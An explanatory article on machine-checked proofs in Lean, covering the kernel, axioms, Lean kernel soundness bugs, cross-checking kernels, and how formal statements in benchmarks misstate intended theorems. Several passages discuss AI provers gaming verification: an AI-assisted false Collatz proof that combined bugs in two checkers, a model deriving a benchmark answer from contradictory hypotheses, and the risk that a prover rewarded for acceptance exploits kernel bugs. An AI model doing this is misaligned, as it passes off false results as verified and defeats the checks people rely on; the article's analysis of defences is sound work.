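# Machine-checked proofs and whether their statements say what was intended

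## What a proof assistant checks and what it takes as given

A proof assistant is a program that checks whether mathematical proofs are valid. People, and lately AI systems, write both the statements and their proofs in a formal language that the program can check. The idea goes back to Automath, which the Dutch mathematician Nicolaas de Bruijn began developing in 1967. Proof assistants in use today include Rocq, Isabelle, HOL Light and Lean, the main example here. Leonardo de Moura started Lean at Microsoft Research in 2013 as a tool for verifying software. Mathematicians began using it a few years later, and a non-profit, the Lean Focused Research Organization, now develops it.

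Mathematicians turned to proof assistants partly because referees cannot always settle whether a long proof is right. In 1998 Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, which holds that no packing of equal spheres is denser than the one greengrocers use for oranges. Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática es correcta sin entenderla* reports that twelve referees for the *Annals of Mathematics* worked on the proof for four years and were "99%" sure of it. Hales decided that only a machine could settle the question, and in 2003 he announced a project to check the proof by computer, which he finished in 2014.

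A machine-checked proof establishes a formal statement, which is a sentence in the formal language. The machine never receives the intended claim, which is what the mathematician had in mind, usually in ordinary words. A formal statement is faithful if it means the same as the intended claim, and a misformalization if it is well formed but not faithful.

### Statements as types, proofs as objects

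Every object in Lean has a type, written after a colon, so `3 : ℕ` means that 3 is a natural number. Lean also treats a mathematical statement as a type, and proving the statement means constructing an object of that type. If Lean's logic is consistent, nobody can construct such an object for a false statement. Statements themselves have the type `Prop`, short for proposition.

A small theorem shows the two parts side by side. It concerns any two propositions `p` and `q`, and the symbol `∧` means "and":

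```
theorem swap (p q : Prop) : p ∧ q → q ∧ p :=
  fun h => ⟨h.2, h.1⟩
```

Everything between the name `swap` and `:=` is the formal statement that if `p` and `q` both hold, then `q` and `p` both hold. Everything after `:=` is the proof, a function that takes a proof `h` of "`p` and `q`" and returns a proof of "`q` and `p`" by putting the two halves of `h` in the opposite order.

Lean checks this pair with its kernel, a small program that accepts or rejects each proof and on which everything else depends. *Type Checking in Lean 4*, a guide to the kernel, describes it as an implementation of Lean's logic with the minimum machinery needed to build expressions and check them. If `h` has type `p ∧ q`, then `h.2` has type `q` and `h.1` has type `p`, so the new pair has type `q ∧ p` and the whole function has type `p ∧ q → q ∧ p`. The kernel compares this with the type before `:=` and accepts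 the proof because the two match, whatever `p` and `q` are about. If the author had written `⟨h.1, h.2⟩`, the function would have had type `p ∧ q → p ∧ q`, and Lean would have rejected it.

Few people write proofs in this bare form. They use tactics, commands that build the proof object for them. *How to read Lean*, an introduction for beginners, takes apart a lemma from school algebra which, for whole numbers, comes to this:

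```
theorem cubes (x y : ℤ) :
    (x - y) * (x^2 + x*y + y^2) = x^3 - y^3 := by
  ring
```

The statement is the middle line together with the declaration that `x` and `y` are integers. The proof is the single word `ring`, a tactic for identities of this sort. Lean uses the tactic to construct a much longer proof object, which the kernel checks like any other. According to Lean's manual, a bug in a tactic does not threaten the soundness of the system because the kernel rejects the faulty object that the tactic produces. The kernel can also have bugs, but that is a separate issue.

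The elaborator, a large piece of software, translates what people write, including abbreviations and familiar symbols, into the core language that the kernel checks. It translates the statement as well as the proof, so the meaning of `+` or `^` in a theorem depends on the definitions in the file and in everything the file imports.

### Axioms, sorry, definitions and Mathlib

An axiom is a statement that Lean accepts without proof. Of the three standard axioms, one makes two propositions equal if each implies the other, one lets a proof pick an element from any nonempty collection, and one concerns quotients, in which related objects count as equal. Users can add more, and the kernel does not test whether an added axiom is true. Someone who declares "0 = 1" as an axiom can then prove anything. The command `#print axioms` lists every axiom on which a theorem depends, directly or through other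 theorems, so a reader can check for any beyond the standard three. In the Lean community's public chat, Rute (2025) accepted that an axiom might stand in for an important earlier result that is too hard to formalize, but thought that each one makes a proof twice as hard to trust.

The word `sorry` takes the place of a missing proof. Lean records it as an axiom, `sorryAx`, which yields a proof of any statement. An author can therefore state a theorem before anyone can prove it. For example, a problem file from the American Institute of Mathematics contains the well-formed but unproved theorem `theorem riemann_hypothesis : RiemannHypothesis := by sorry`. A file that deliberately fixes a statement in this way for others to prove is called a challenge file. In a toy example from de Moura's slides *Machine-Checked Mathematics in the Age of AI*, the challenge asks for a number `large` and a proof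 that 37 is less than `large`, and the solution supplies 38 and a one-word proof.

Lean's editor puts two blue check marks beside a theorem once the kernel has accepted it, even if the theorem relies on an earlier one whose proof was left unfinished with a forgotten `sorry`. The gap shows up in the list of axioms the theorem depends on.

A definition gives a name to an object. The kernel checks that the object has the type its author declared, and adding a definition, unlike adding an axiom, cannot introduce a contradiction. Nothing in the check, however, tells whether the name suits the object. An author could write

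```
def IsPrime (n : ℕ) : Prop := n % 2 = 1
```

and Lean would accept it, although the property it defines is that of being odd. A theorem that there are infinitely many numbers with the property `IsPrime` would then have a very easy proof, and the kernel would be right to pass it. To know what a formal statement means, a reader has to know all the definitions it uses, and the definitions which those use in turn.

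For most mathematics, the definitions come from Mathlib, Lean's main library, which volunteers began in 2017. Rothgang, in *Introduction to Mathlib*, counts 285,000 theorems about 135,000 definitions (many of the definitions generated automatically), 770 contributors and 60 reviewers, of whom 28 are maintainers who can accept contributions. Review matters because the kernel does not check whether each definition captures the notion it names. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London who leads a project to formalize Fermat's Last Theorem, argues in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on his blog Xena, that people can trust Mathlib because human experts have carefully checked it. Mathlib does not cover all of mathematics. Buzzard points to a proposed formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous open problem in geometry, that needs more than 10,000 further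 lines of code for its definitions alone.

### Three questions inside "checked in Lean"

The phrase "checked in Lean" runs together three questions:

- Does the formal proof establish the formal statement?
- Does the formal statement match the intended claim?
- Does the formal proof follow the written proof?

The kernel checks only whether the proof establishes the formal statement. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* warns readers to distinguish the validity of a proof from the meaning of the theorem, and describes four increasingly strict checks. A user can look at the check marks in the editor, print the axioms, run the stored proofs through the kernel again, or use a tool that builds an untrusted proof in isolation and compares its statement with a challenge file. All four assume that somebody has written the formal statement correctly. Even the strictest check cannot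 rule out human error or a misleading presentation in the challenge file.

A proof assistant cannot check whether a formal statement matches the intended claim, because it has access only to the formal statement. People have to read the statement and compare the two. Sometimes a glance is enough to find a mismatch. Buzzard reports that of 290 theorems with Lean code that OpenAI released in October 2026, about 38 have code that does not state the main theorem of the accompanying paper, though OpenAI never claimed that it did. Other cases call for expert judgement. OpenAI's proof on the Navier–Stokes problem, a prize question about the equations of fluid flow, has passed Lean's check, but mathematicians were still discussing whether it answered the original question when Superinteressante's *Um brasileiro nos bastidores de uma revolução na matemática* appeared.

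People ask less often whether the formal proof follows the written one, and for many purposes they do not need to. If a faithful statement has a valid formal proof, the theorem holds, whatever the paper argues. But the paper's own argument may still be unsound, because the formal proof may take another route or quietly repair a gap in the written version. Lean cannot detect the difference, since its logic treats any two proofs of the same statement as equal. A reader who wants to reuse the paper's method, and not just cite its theorem, gets limited assurance from the Lean file.

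Buzzard's post divides the problem differently, into four questions to ask of a Lean project, especially one written by an AI system: whether the statement is the right one, whether the code compiles, whether it proves exactly that statement, and whether it exploits a flaw in Lean. The last three concern whether the proof establishes the formal statement, and software can do nearly all of that checking. His list doesn't cover the written proof.

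### A false Fermat's Last Theorem

Fermat's Last Theorem is the claim that no positive whole numbers *a*, *b*, *c* satisfy *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* = *cⁿ* when the exponent *n* is 3 or more. Buzzard uses it to show how a statement can go wrong in plain sight. He writes a definition in two lines. The first names the new object `FermatsLastTheorem` and gives its type as `Prop`, and the second holds its content:

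```
∀ a b c n : ℕ, n ≥ 3 → a^n + b^n ≠ c^n
```

In words, for all natural numbers *a*, *b*, *c* and *n*, if *n* is at least 3, then *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* does not equal *cⁿ*. This would match the theorem if the natural numbers started at 1, as many mathematicians define them, but Lean starts them at 0. The formal statement is therefore false, because both sides equal 0 when *a* = *b* = *c* = 0 and *n* = 3.

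Lean compiles the definition because compiling it only involves checking types. The letters stand for natural numbers, and powers and sums of natural numbers are also natural numbers. Putting `≠` between two natural numbers gives a proposition, and adding a condition or "for all" in front of a proposition gives another proposition. The whole expression therefore has type `Prop`, the type declared in the first line. The false statement `2 + 2 = 5` would compile for the same reason. Lean could hardly be stricter, because mathematicians need to write down false statements to refute them, and open ones before they know whether they are true.

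On the account of proofs as objects, a proof of the statement would be a function that takes any four natural numbers, along with a proof that the last is at least 3, and returns a proof that the two sides differ. Given 0, 0, 0 and 3, it would return a proof that 0³ + 0³ differs from 0³. But calculation proves that they are equal, so the two proofs together would give a contradiction. As long as the logic is consistent and the kernel implements it correctly, no such function exists, and Lean will reject any attempted proof. The statement's negation has a short proof, which Lean would accept. Adding the condition that *a*, *b* and *c* are not zero repairs the statement.

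In this case the kernel gives some protection against a bad statement, but only indirectly. Attempts at a proof would keep failing, as they also do with a hard theorem, until someone noticed the zeros. The protection also depends on the mistake having made the statement false. If the author had excluded the zeros but written 4 in place of the exponent *n*, the statement would be true, a case that Fermat himself proved. A proof of it would compile, and the file could still be named `FermatsLastTheorem`. A mathematician competent in Lean would catch either mistake in a statement this short, as Buzzard remarks of his own version, but such mistakes get harder to catch as the underlying definitions grow longer.

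### Proofs too long to read

For most of Lean's history, the people who wrote a formal proof also understood the mathematics, so they had a fair chance of noticing a misstatement as they worked. This is less often the case now that AI systems can write the proofs. In September 2026 the blog Computational Complexity (2026) remarked that nobody needs to write Lean code by hand any more, because AI will generate it. That month, AI agents produced Anthropic's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which runs to 13 million lines. In that case, at least, there was already a published proof, which mathematicians had studied since the 1990s.

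The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, had no such support. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, produced it with the company's model Claude and released it on 20 November 2026 as some 17 million lines of Lean code. He said that, printed out, it would be far too long for any human to check. A day later the Lean organization gave a verdict of "full confidence", which Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* described as the nearest thing to confirmation anyone could offer for now. The Lean and Mathlib organizations certified "both the statement and the proof" in a joint statement reproduced in Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), and they were right to name the two separately. The proof went through several independent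 checkers. The statement was the same `RiemannHypothesis` that appears above the blank in the American Institute of Mathematics file, a one-line definition that was already in Mathlib and not written by Alpöge.

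## How far the checker itself can be trusted

When nobody can read a proof, confidence in it depends on the program that checked it. Proof assistants do the checking in a small kernel, so only a short piece of code has to be correct. The kernel applies the same rules to every line, however long the proof is.

Lean can also write out its finished proof objects so that, as *Type Checking in Lean 4* explains, another program can verify them without relying on the rest of the system. This is the idea behind the de Bruijn criterion, named after the creator of Automath, that a proof assistant should produce proofs that a simple, independent program can check.

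Lean's kernel is small only by comparison with the software around it. It must work out the type of any expression and decide whether two expressions are equal, which can require running a computation. It also processes inductive types, which an author defines by listing the ways to build their members. For example, a natural number is either zero or the successor of another natural number. The kernel derives the rules for reasoning about each inductive type. A mistake in any of this code could lead the kernel to accept a false theorem.

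Anyone who accepts a Lean proof trusts that the kernel's code is correct and that Lean's logic, with its three standard axioms, is consistent. If the proof uses the result of running compiled code, the compiler must also be correct. Readers also rely on the display, which shows the statement in symbols that the file's author may have defined.

### A disproof of the Collatz conjecture

The Collatz conjecture is that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd, you will always reach 1. On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar, a researcher in formal verification, published a Lean proof that the conjecture is false, which he had produced with AI assistance. The proof contained no `sorry`, and Lean's kernel accepted it. So did a slightly outdated version of Nanoda, the main independent kernel for Lean, which Chris Bailey wrote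 in Rust.

Three days later Kiran Gopinathan reduced the proof to a short proof of `False`. Every proposition follows from `False`, so a kernel that accepts a proof of it will accept a proof of anything. He reported the bug, number 14576, and the developers had a fix ready within an hour. The corrected version, described in the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026), came out the same day. Leonardo de Moura published a postmortem on 1 August, and skybrian posted long extracts from it on the forum Tildes in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*.

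The fault was in how the kernel handled nested inductive types, whose definitions refer to themselves inside another type, as when a tree is defined as a list of smaller trees. The kernel handles such a definition by generating an auxiliary type. The containing type, here the list, takes parameters, and if it did not use one of them to build its members, the auxiliary type omitted that parameter. The kernel then never checked that the argument in that position had the right type. Ordinary Lean code could not trigger the bug, because the software in front of the kernel does make this check, so only a program that sent a definition straight to the kernel could exploit it. De Moura called it an implementation bug rather than a hole in Lean's theory, because the rules of the logic required the check and the code left it out.

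Nanoda did check that argument, but Kumar's proof got past it through an unrelated bug. Nanoda was missing a check on the name of a type when a proof extracts one component of an object. Jeremy Chen had already reported that bug, and a fix had come out a week before Gopinathan's report. The proof was constructed so that the expression Lean's kernel never inspected was one that the old Nanoda accepted. Kumar thought the timing of the two discoveries was a coincidence, but could not rule out that the AI model had seen the Nanoda report. Joachim Breitner, who reviewed the fix to Lean, suggested that models able to find such bugs had simply become available.

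The case limits a common argument for cross-checking. As the Hindustan Times put it, people have written versions of the kernel in several programming languages, and a bug in one is unlikely to be present in another. This is a good argument about accidental errors, since a proof that happens to trigger a bug in one kernel will almost certainly fail in the next. It is weaker when a person or an AI system is searching for a proof that every checker will accept, because the search can combine different bugs. De Moura concluded that checking with an independent kernel still works, since the false proof needed two distinct bugs, but that users need current versions of both programs.

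The second kernel also has to be truly independent of the first. Mario Carneiro's lean4lean, a kernel written in Lean, also had bug 14576 because its code for handling inductive types was ported from the official kernel.

Other bugs came to light that summer. Patrick Hulin found one with the help of OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol, and the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026) recorded the fix on 22 July, three days before the Collatz proof appeared. Exploiting the bug required a malicious program running in the same process as the kernel, and such a program already had cruder ways of getting a bad proof accepted. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.0* (2026), from 10 August, lists twelve changes to the kernel and the code around it. The developers classed five as fixes for soundness bugs, which can let a false theorem through, and a sixth as a possible one. Two of the five bugs,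 including 14576, affected even people who used Comparator, the tool behind the strictest check in Lean's manual, unless they also ran an external checker such as Nanoda.

Some of these fixes probably came from people looking harder after July, but the kernel still had more holes than its reputation suggested. Lean is not unusual in this. The Machine Logic blog post *Why is it all in the kernel?* notes that people have found soundness bugs in Isabelle and many other proof assistants, and its title suggests a remedy, putting less in the kernel.

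### Fermat's Last Theorem in a few lines

Some proofs depend on long calculations. The Lean tactic `native_decide` speeds up these calculations by compiling and running them, then using an axiom to accept the answer in the proof. The theorem then depends on the compiled code giving the same answer as the definition in Lean's logic.

In September the security firm Trail of Bits found a function whose compiled version behaved differently from its logical definition. The function, described in the firm's *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*, cuts a piece out of a string of text. For a piece at an extremely distant position, the logical definition gives the empty string, but the compiled version returned the whole string. Lean could therefore prove both that the piece was empty and that it was not. The firm used this contradiction to derive Fermat's Last Theorem, with blue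 check marks beside it in the editor.

The bug affected all stable versions of Lean up to 4.33.1, and the firm found it while testing GPT-5.6 on code review. Lean's developers fixed the memory-safety problem within about three hours of the report, but the disagreement between the two versions of the function took five days to fix. Similar bugs had turned up before. In November 2025, for example, Henrik Böving fixed another compiler error that led to a contradiction.

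Trail of Bits stressed that the kernel was not at fault. The false proof relied on a fourth axiom, which the command `#print axioms` listed after the three standard ones.

### What each defence excludes

Listing the axioms a proof uses is the easiest defence, and it would have exposed the Trail of Bits proof immediately. The Lean community's *Did you prove it?* includes this check among the basic conditions for a claimed proof, which may use only the three standard axioms. The check catches a forgotten `sorry`, an added assumption, or reliance on compiled code. It doesn't protect against a kernel bug, because a proof that exploits one needs no extra axiom. Rute also pointed out that the command that prints the axioms is part of the user interface and may have bugs, so he wanted checkers to determine the axioms themselves.

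Building a Lean project runs code, because tactics are programs, and a program in the source files can interfere with Lean before the proof is checked. The Lean Language Reference includes unreviewed AI-generated proofs among the possibly malicious ones for which this matters. The remedy is to build the project in isolation, write out the proof objects as plain data, and check the data elsewhere. The data contain no code to run, so this protects against bugs like Hulin's, which require a hostile program running alongside the kernel. It does not protect against bug 14576, because the faulty definition is part of the data.

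Against bugs in the kernel, the main defence is to replay the exported proof in other kernels. There are now many to choose from. In February 2026 Joachim Breitner counted five, three of them complete. By 28 November the Lean Kernel Arena, a public site that tests such programs, listed 36 entries, in languages that include COBOL, Fortran and the typesetting system TeX. The site runs each entry on 97 invalid proofs and 150 valid ones. Nine of the 36 still accepted at least one invalid proof, and several entries are variants of one another, so the choice of checker matters more than the number. The results for five of the best known were:

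| Checker | Written in | Invalid proofs (97) | Valid proofs (150) | Time for Mathlib |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official kernel | C++ | all rejected | all accepted | 33.7 min |
| Nanoda | Rust | all rejected | 148 accepted, 2 without verdict | 16.0 min |
| lean4lean | Lean | all rejected | 143 accepted, 7 wrongly rejected | 40.3 min |
| con-leche | Lean | 94 rejected, 3 without verdict | 144 accepted, 6 without verdict | 17.0 min |
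| con-ron | Rust | 94 rejected, 3 without verdict | 144 accepted, 6 without verdict | 9.6 min |

A checker with a good score avoids the mistakes people have thought to test for, but it may still make others.

The last two checkers in the table, con-leche and con-ron, come with a stronger guarantee. According to the Lean and Mathlib communities' joint statement in Mint, both have formal proofs that they cannot accept an incorrect proof. Reaching no verdict doesn't compromise soundness, but they can't help a user whose proof needs a feature they don't support.

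Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that a consistent system as strong as Lean's logic cannot prove its own consistency. One can prove inside Lean that a checker follows Lean's rules, but proving that it will never accept a contradiction requires a further assumption. A theorem about a program also concerns the program's definition, whereas the computer runs compiled code, and the Trail of Bits bug was a mismatch between the two. Verifying a checker therefore removes most of the places where it could go wrong, but the compiler and the hardware can still introduce errors.

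People now use these defences together. *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (unwire.hk, 2026) reports that the mathematician Andrew Sutherland audited the axioms used in the Riemann hypothesis proof and checked it with Lean's kernel, Nanoda and con-leche.

### How close to perfect

For someone who writes ordinary Lean and wants a valid proof, the check is almost perfect. Ordinary code could not trigger bug 14576, and the string function went wrong only at positions that no sensible calculation would use.

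An AI system that is rewarded when the checker accepts its proof is a harder case. Within a few months, AI models helped find Hulin's bug, produce the Collatz proof and uncover the string bug. An equally skilled prover that had not been told to report such bugs might exploit them instead. If a single checker accepts the source files of a proof from such a system, that is weak evidence that the proof is sound. The evidence is much stronger if the proof uses only the standard axioms, and if current versions of Lean's kernel, Nanoda and a verified checker all accept it from an inert export. A false theorem could then pass only if Lean's logic were inconsistent or if one proof could exploit separate faults in all three programs. Nobody has a sound way to quantify that risk, but it looks far smaller than the doubt that the referees of the Kepler proof were left with.

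### What all the checkers leave out

The displayed statement needs a separate safeguard, because a file can give a familiar symbol an unusual meaning and so make a theorem look like a different claim from the one it expresses. The Lean Language Reference mentions that some external checkers can print the statement in a raw form that notation changes do not affect.

Even a perfect display would only show the reader what the formal statement is. The misnamed definition `IsPrime` from earlier, which describes odd numbers, allows this theorem:

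```
theorem infinitely_many_primes (n : ℕ) : ∃ p, n < p ∧ IsPrime p :=
  ⟨2 * n + 1, by omega, by unfold IsPrime; omega⟩
```

The proof uses the number 2*n* + 1, which is larger than *n* and odd, and the tactic `omega` does the arithmetic. It contains no `sorry`, no compiled code and no axiom beyond the standard three. Every sound kernel that supports the features it uses, including verified checkers, will accept it from an inert export, but this doesn't change the theorem's statement, which is about odd numbers.

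## How a formal statement comes to differ from the intended claim

The theorem about odd numbers is true and its proof is valid, but it gives no reason to believe that there are infinitely many primes. In general, let I be the intended claim and F the formal statement. F is equivalent to I if each implies the other, stronger if only F implies I, weaker if only I implies F, and unrelated if neither implies the other. A proof of F supports I only as far as F implies I, and a disproof of F counts against I only as far as I implies F.

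| F compared with I | A proof of F | A disproof of F |
|---|---|---|
| Equivalent | establishes I | refutes I |
| Stronger | establishes I | leaves I open |
| Weaker | leaves I open | refutes I |
| Unrelated | leaves I open | leaves I open |

When the formal statement F is weaker than the intended claim I, or unrelated to it, people can mistake a proof of F for a proof of I. This is a false success. When F is stronger than I, or unrelated to it, F can be false even though I is true. A prover that cannot prove F, or that refutes it, then seems to have failed at I. This is a false failure. People are more likely to notice a false failure, as with the earlier false version of Fermat's Last Theorem, because they stop looking after a false success.

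In ordinary logic, a false statement implies everything and any two true statements imply each other, so Fermat's Last Theorem is equivalent to 2 + 2 = 4. *The Faithfulness Gap* (Mohammad and Sheikh, 2026) calls a formal statement F faithful to an intended claim I if F is provably equivalent to nearly all the formal versions of I that competent mathematicians would accept. Taken literally, this definition makes any theorem a faithful version of any other. A reader needs an argument from F to I that doesn't depend on already having a proof of I or a refutation of F. Mohammad and Sheikh's software comes closer to this than their definition does, because it allows only 30 seconds for each attempt to prove an implication.

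Lean cannot check the step from a formal statement F to the intended claim I, because I is not a formal statement. Someone could write a second formal statement G and have Lean check that F implies G, but whether G implies I would still be unchecked. Programmers can at least run a program and look at its output, whereas Mohammad and Sheikh write that there is "no executable bridge" between an English sentence and a formula.

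### Three versions of the extreme value theorem

Mohammad and Sheikh illustrate the problem with the sentence "Every continuous function on a compact set attains its maximum." A compact set of real numbers is one that is closed and bounded, such as the interval from 0 to 1 with both ends included. A faithful formal statement is:

```
theorem evt {K : Set ℝ} (hK : IsCompact K) (hne : K.Nonempty)
    {f : ℝ → ℝ} (hf : ContinuousOn f K) :
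    ∃ x ∈ K, ∀ y ∈ K, f y ≤ f x
```

The hypotheses are that K is compact and nonempty and that f is continuous on K. The conclusion is that some x in K satisfies f(y) ≤ f(x) for every y in K.

Without the hypothesis `hne`, the statement is false. The empty set is compact, and every function is continuous on it because there is no point where continuity could fail. But the conclusion requires a member of K, and the empty set has none, as Lean can confirm:

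```
example (f : ℝ → ℝ) :
    ¬ ∃ x ∈ (∅ : Set ℝ), ∀ y ∈ (∅ : Set ℝ), f y ≤ f x := by simp
```

The false version is the more literal translation. The English sentence doesn't say that K is nonempty, because mathematicians don't have the empty set in mind, so the translator must add that hypothesis. Intervals raise the same problem. Ma's lecture notes, *Natural-Language Mathematical Statements to Formal Statements* (2026), list *a* ≤ *b* among the hidden assumptions in "a continuous function on [*a*, *b*] attains a maximum". The assumption has to be stated in Lean because the interval from 3 to 2 is a valid set there, and it is empty.

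The false version is stronger than the intended claim, since it covers every intended case and one more. It can therefore only produce a false failure. Swapping "there exists" and "for all" in the conclusion has the opposite effect:

```
theorem evt_swapped {K : Set ℝ} (hK : IsCompact K) (hne : K.Nonempty)
    {f : ℝ → ℝ} (hf : ContinuousOn f K) :
    ∀ y ∈ K, ∃ x ∈ K, f y ≤ f x :=
  fun y hy => ⟨y, hy, le_refl (f y)⟩
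```

If the extreme value theorem is formalized as "for every y there is an x with f(y) ≤ f(x)", x may depend on y. The proof can then choose x = y, since every number is at most itself. It never uses compactness or continuity, which should make a reader suspicious. The statement also holds for f(x) = x on the open interval (0, 1), where the function has no maximum. Mohammad and Sheikh call this version unrelated to the extreme value theorem, but it is a weaker statement, since an x that works for every y at once also works for each y separately. A prover's success on this version looks the same as success on the real theorem.

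Swapping quantifiers in the other direction makes a statement stronger. A function f is continuous at x if for every ε > 0 there is a δ > 0 such that f changes by less than ε within a distance δ of x. If the translator puts δ first, the result is:

```
∃ δ > 0, ∀ ε > 0, ∀ y, |y - x| < δ → |f y - f x| < ε
```

If a formal definition of continuity at x puts "there exists δ" before "for every ε", one δ has to work for every ε, so f must be constant near x. Even f(y) = y fails this definition. For any δ, the point x + δ/2 is within δ of x, but f(x + δ/2) differs from f(x) by δ/2, which is not less than ε when ε = δ/2.

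### Conditions left out

Missing hypotheses are not always as subtle as the empty set. Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026), in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, examined several benchmarks, the sets of formal problems on which developers test AI provers. One item, from the 1991 Asian Pacific Mathematics Olympiad, concerns 997 points in the plane. Someone joins every two of them by a segment and colours its midpoint red, and the task is to show that there are at least 1991 red points. The benchmark's first version was:

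```
theorem apmo_1991_p2 (points : Fin 997 → ℝ × ℝ) :
    (red_points points).card ≥ 1991
```

Here `points` is a list of 997 points, and the list may contain the same point 997 times, in which case there is only one red point. The repaired version adds the hypothesis that the points are distinct. It also corrects the definition of `red_points`, which had counted each point as the midpoint between itself and itself. For 997 equally spaced points on a line, counting these extra midpoints raises the total from 1991 to 1993. Adding distinctness alone would therefore have made the theorem slightly weaker than the original problem.

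A theorem remains true when its formal statement omits a hypothesis it did not need. For example, an exercise in a linear algebra textbook by Sheldon Axler asks for a proof that, for a linear map T on a finite-dimensional space V, some subspace U of V meets the null space of T only in 0 and has the whole range of T as its image. The Lean version omits "finite-dimensional". The theorem is still true, although Ammanamanchi and colleagues say that it needs this hypothesis. With the axiom of choice, every subspace of any vector space has a complement, and a complement of the null space will serve as U. The formal statement is stronger than the exercise, so a proof of it would also prove the exercise.

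The direction of such errors is easy to confuse. Ammanamanchi and colleagues describe omissions in general as leaving a statement weaker and easier to prove, and Ma lists extra hypotheses under statements that are "too strong". For hypotheses the opposite is true. A hypothesis limits the cases that a theorem covers, so removing one strengthens the theorem and adding one weakens it. Dropping a condition from the conclusion does make the theorem weaker. Another textbook exercise is to prove that a group with 312 elements has a normal Sylow *p*-subgroup for some prime *p* dividing 312. A Sylow *p*-subgroup is a maximal subgroup among those in which the order of every element is a power of *p*. The formal conclusion was:

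```
∃ (p : ℕ) (P : Sylow p G), P.Normal
```

The formal statement does not require *p* to be prime or to divide 312. Choosing *p* = 1 gives the subgroup that contains only the identity, which is normal in every group, so the statement can be proved without solving the exercise.

### Hypotheses that can never hold

A vacuous statement is true only because its hypotheses can never hold together. Since no case satisfies them, any conclusion follows. The mistake is often hard to see, as in this item from the benchmark FormalMath:

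```
theorem algebra_56552 (a : ℕ → ℕ)
    (ha : ∀ n, ∑ d ∈ n.divisors, a d = 2 ^ n) :
    ∀ n, n ∣ a n :=
  absurd (ha 0) (by simp)
```

The original problem concerns a sequence in which, for every positive *n*, the terms *a_d* over all divisors *d* of *n* add up to 2ⁿ. The task is to show that *n* divides *a_n*, which takes some work. The Lean hypothesis also covers *n* = 0. Mathlib defines the set of divisors of 0 as empty, so the sum is 0, while 2⁰ is 1. The hypothesis therefore requires 0 = 1, so no sequence satisfies it and the one-line proof above is enough. Ammanamanchi and colleagues list the error as a failure to exclude *n* = 0, but here it makes the whole formal statement vacuously true.

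A model exploited contradictory hypotheses in the formal version of a problem proposed for the 2011 International Mathematical Olympiad. The problem concerns an infinite periodic word whose shortest period is N. The formal version expressed "shortest" as the condition that no natural number below N is a period. But 0 is below N, and shifting any word by 0 leaves it unchanged, so 0 always counts as a period. The model proved `False` from this contradiction and then derived the required conclusion from `False`. In another benchmark item, the contradiction came from cyclic notation. The problem had an increasing sequence *a*₁ < … < *a_n* and the convention that *a_{n+1}* means *a*₁. The formal version made the whole list strictly increasing, including the extra last entry, so that entry had to be both greater than the first and equal to it.

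One way to expose a vacuous statement is to try to prove `False` from its hypotheses alone. Constructing an example that satisfies all the hypotheses rules out vacuity.

### Default values

In Lean, division of real numbers is a function that must return a real number for every pair of inputs, including pairs where the divisor is 0. Mathlib therefore assigns a default value where the operation has no ordinary meaning:

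```
example : (1 : ℝ) / 0 = 0 := by simp
example : (2 : ℕ) - 3 = 0 := rfl
```

Subtraction of natural numbers stops at 0 because they include no −1. Such conventions do not make the logic inconsistent. In Mathlib, the law that *a*/*b* times *b* equals *a* is a theorem only under the hypothesis that *b* is not 0. The default value is not always 0. For example, the remainder of *n* on division by 0 is *n*, and the logarithm of −*x* equals the logarithm of *x*. Ammanamanchi and colleagues mistakenly give 0 as the logarithm of every negative number, so even people who audit formal statements can get a default wrong.

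A default value can make a false claim provable. No real number has 0 as its reciprocal, but Lean accepts this:

```
example : ∃ x : ℝ, 1 / x = 0 := ⟨0, by simp⟩
```

Numbering terms from 0, as Lean usually does, can make a true claim false. One textbook inequality is that (∑ *a_j b_j*)² is at most (∑ *j a_j*²)(∑ *b_j*²/*j*), where *j* runs from 1 to *n*. In the formal version, *j* starts at 0. With a single term, *a*₀ = *b*₀ = 1, the left side is 1. On the right, the first sum is 0 because its only term is multiplied by 0, and the second is 0 because Lean defines division by 0 to be 0. The inequality therefore becomes 1 ≤ 0.

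Derivatives have the same problem. Ma uses the step function H, which is 0 for negative numbers and 1 from 0 onwards:

```
noncomputable def H : ℝ → ℝ :=
  Set.indicator (Set.Ici 0) (fun _ => 1)
```

A function H that jumps at 0 has no derivative there. Mathlib's `deriv` returns 0 where no derivative exists, so `deriv H 0 = 0` is true. Formalizing "the derivative of f at 0 is 0" as `deriv f 0 = 0` therefore wrongly includes functions that jump at 0. `HasDerivAt f 0 0` has the intended meaning, because it requires that the derivative exist and equal 0.

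### The wrong kind of number

Lean sometimes has to guess the type of a number, and its guess may not suit the problem. One benchmark item formalizes the claim that 5 is the smallest integer *n* for which 1/2 is less than *n*/9:

```
theorem omni_theorem_2926 : IsLeast {n | 1/2 < n/9} 5
```

The statement gives no types, so Lean takes all the numbers to be natural numbers, for which division rounds down. Then 1/2 is 0, and *n*/9 is 0 until *n* reaches 9. The smallest *n* for which *n*/9 is greater than 1/2 is therefore 9, which makes the theorem false.

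Subtraction can even turn a claim around. Let M be the set of numbers *a*² + 1 and N the set of numbers *b*² − 4*b* + 5, for positive integers *a* and *b*. Since *b*² − 4*b* + 5 equals (*b* − 2)² + 1, N contains every member of M and also the number 1. FormalMath has the claim as:

```
{x : ℕ | ∃ a : ℕ, 0 < a ∧ x = a^2 + 1} ⊂
  {x : ℕ | ∃ b : ℕ, 0 < b ∧ x = b^2 - 4 * b + 5}
```

For *b* = 1, 2 and 3, the subtraction *b*² − 4*b* gives 0, so the whole expression gives 5 instead of 2, 1 and 2. N no longer contains 1 or 2, but M still contains 2. In the formal version, N is inside M, which is the reverse of the claim.

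### Brackets and undeclared letters

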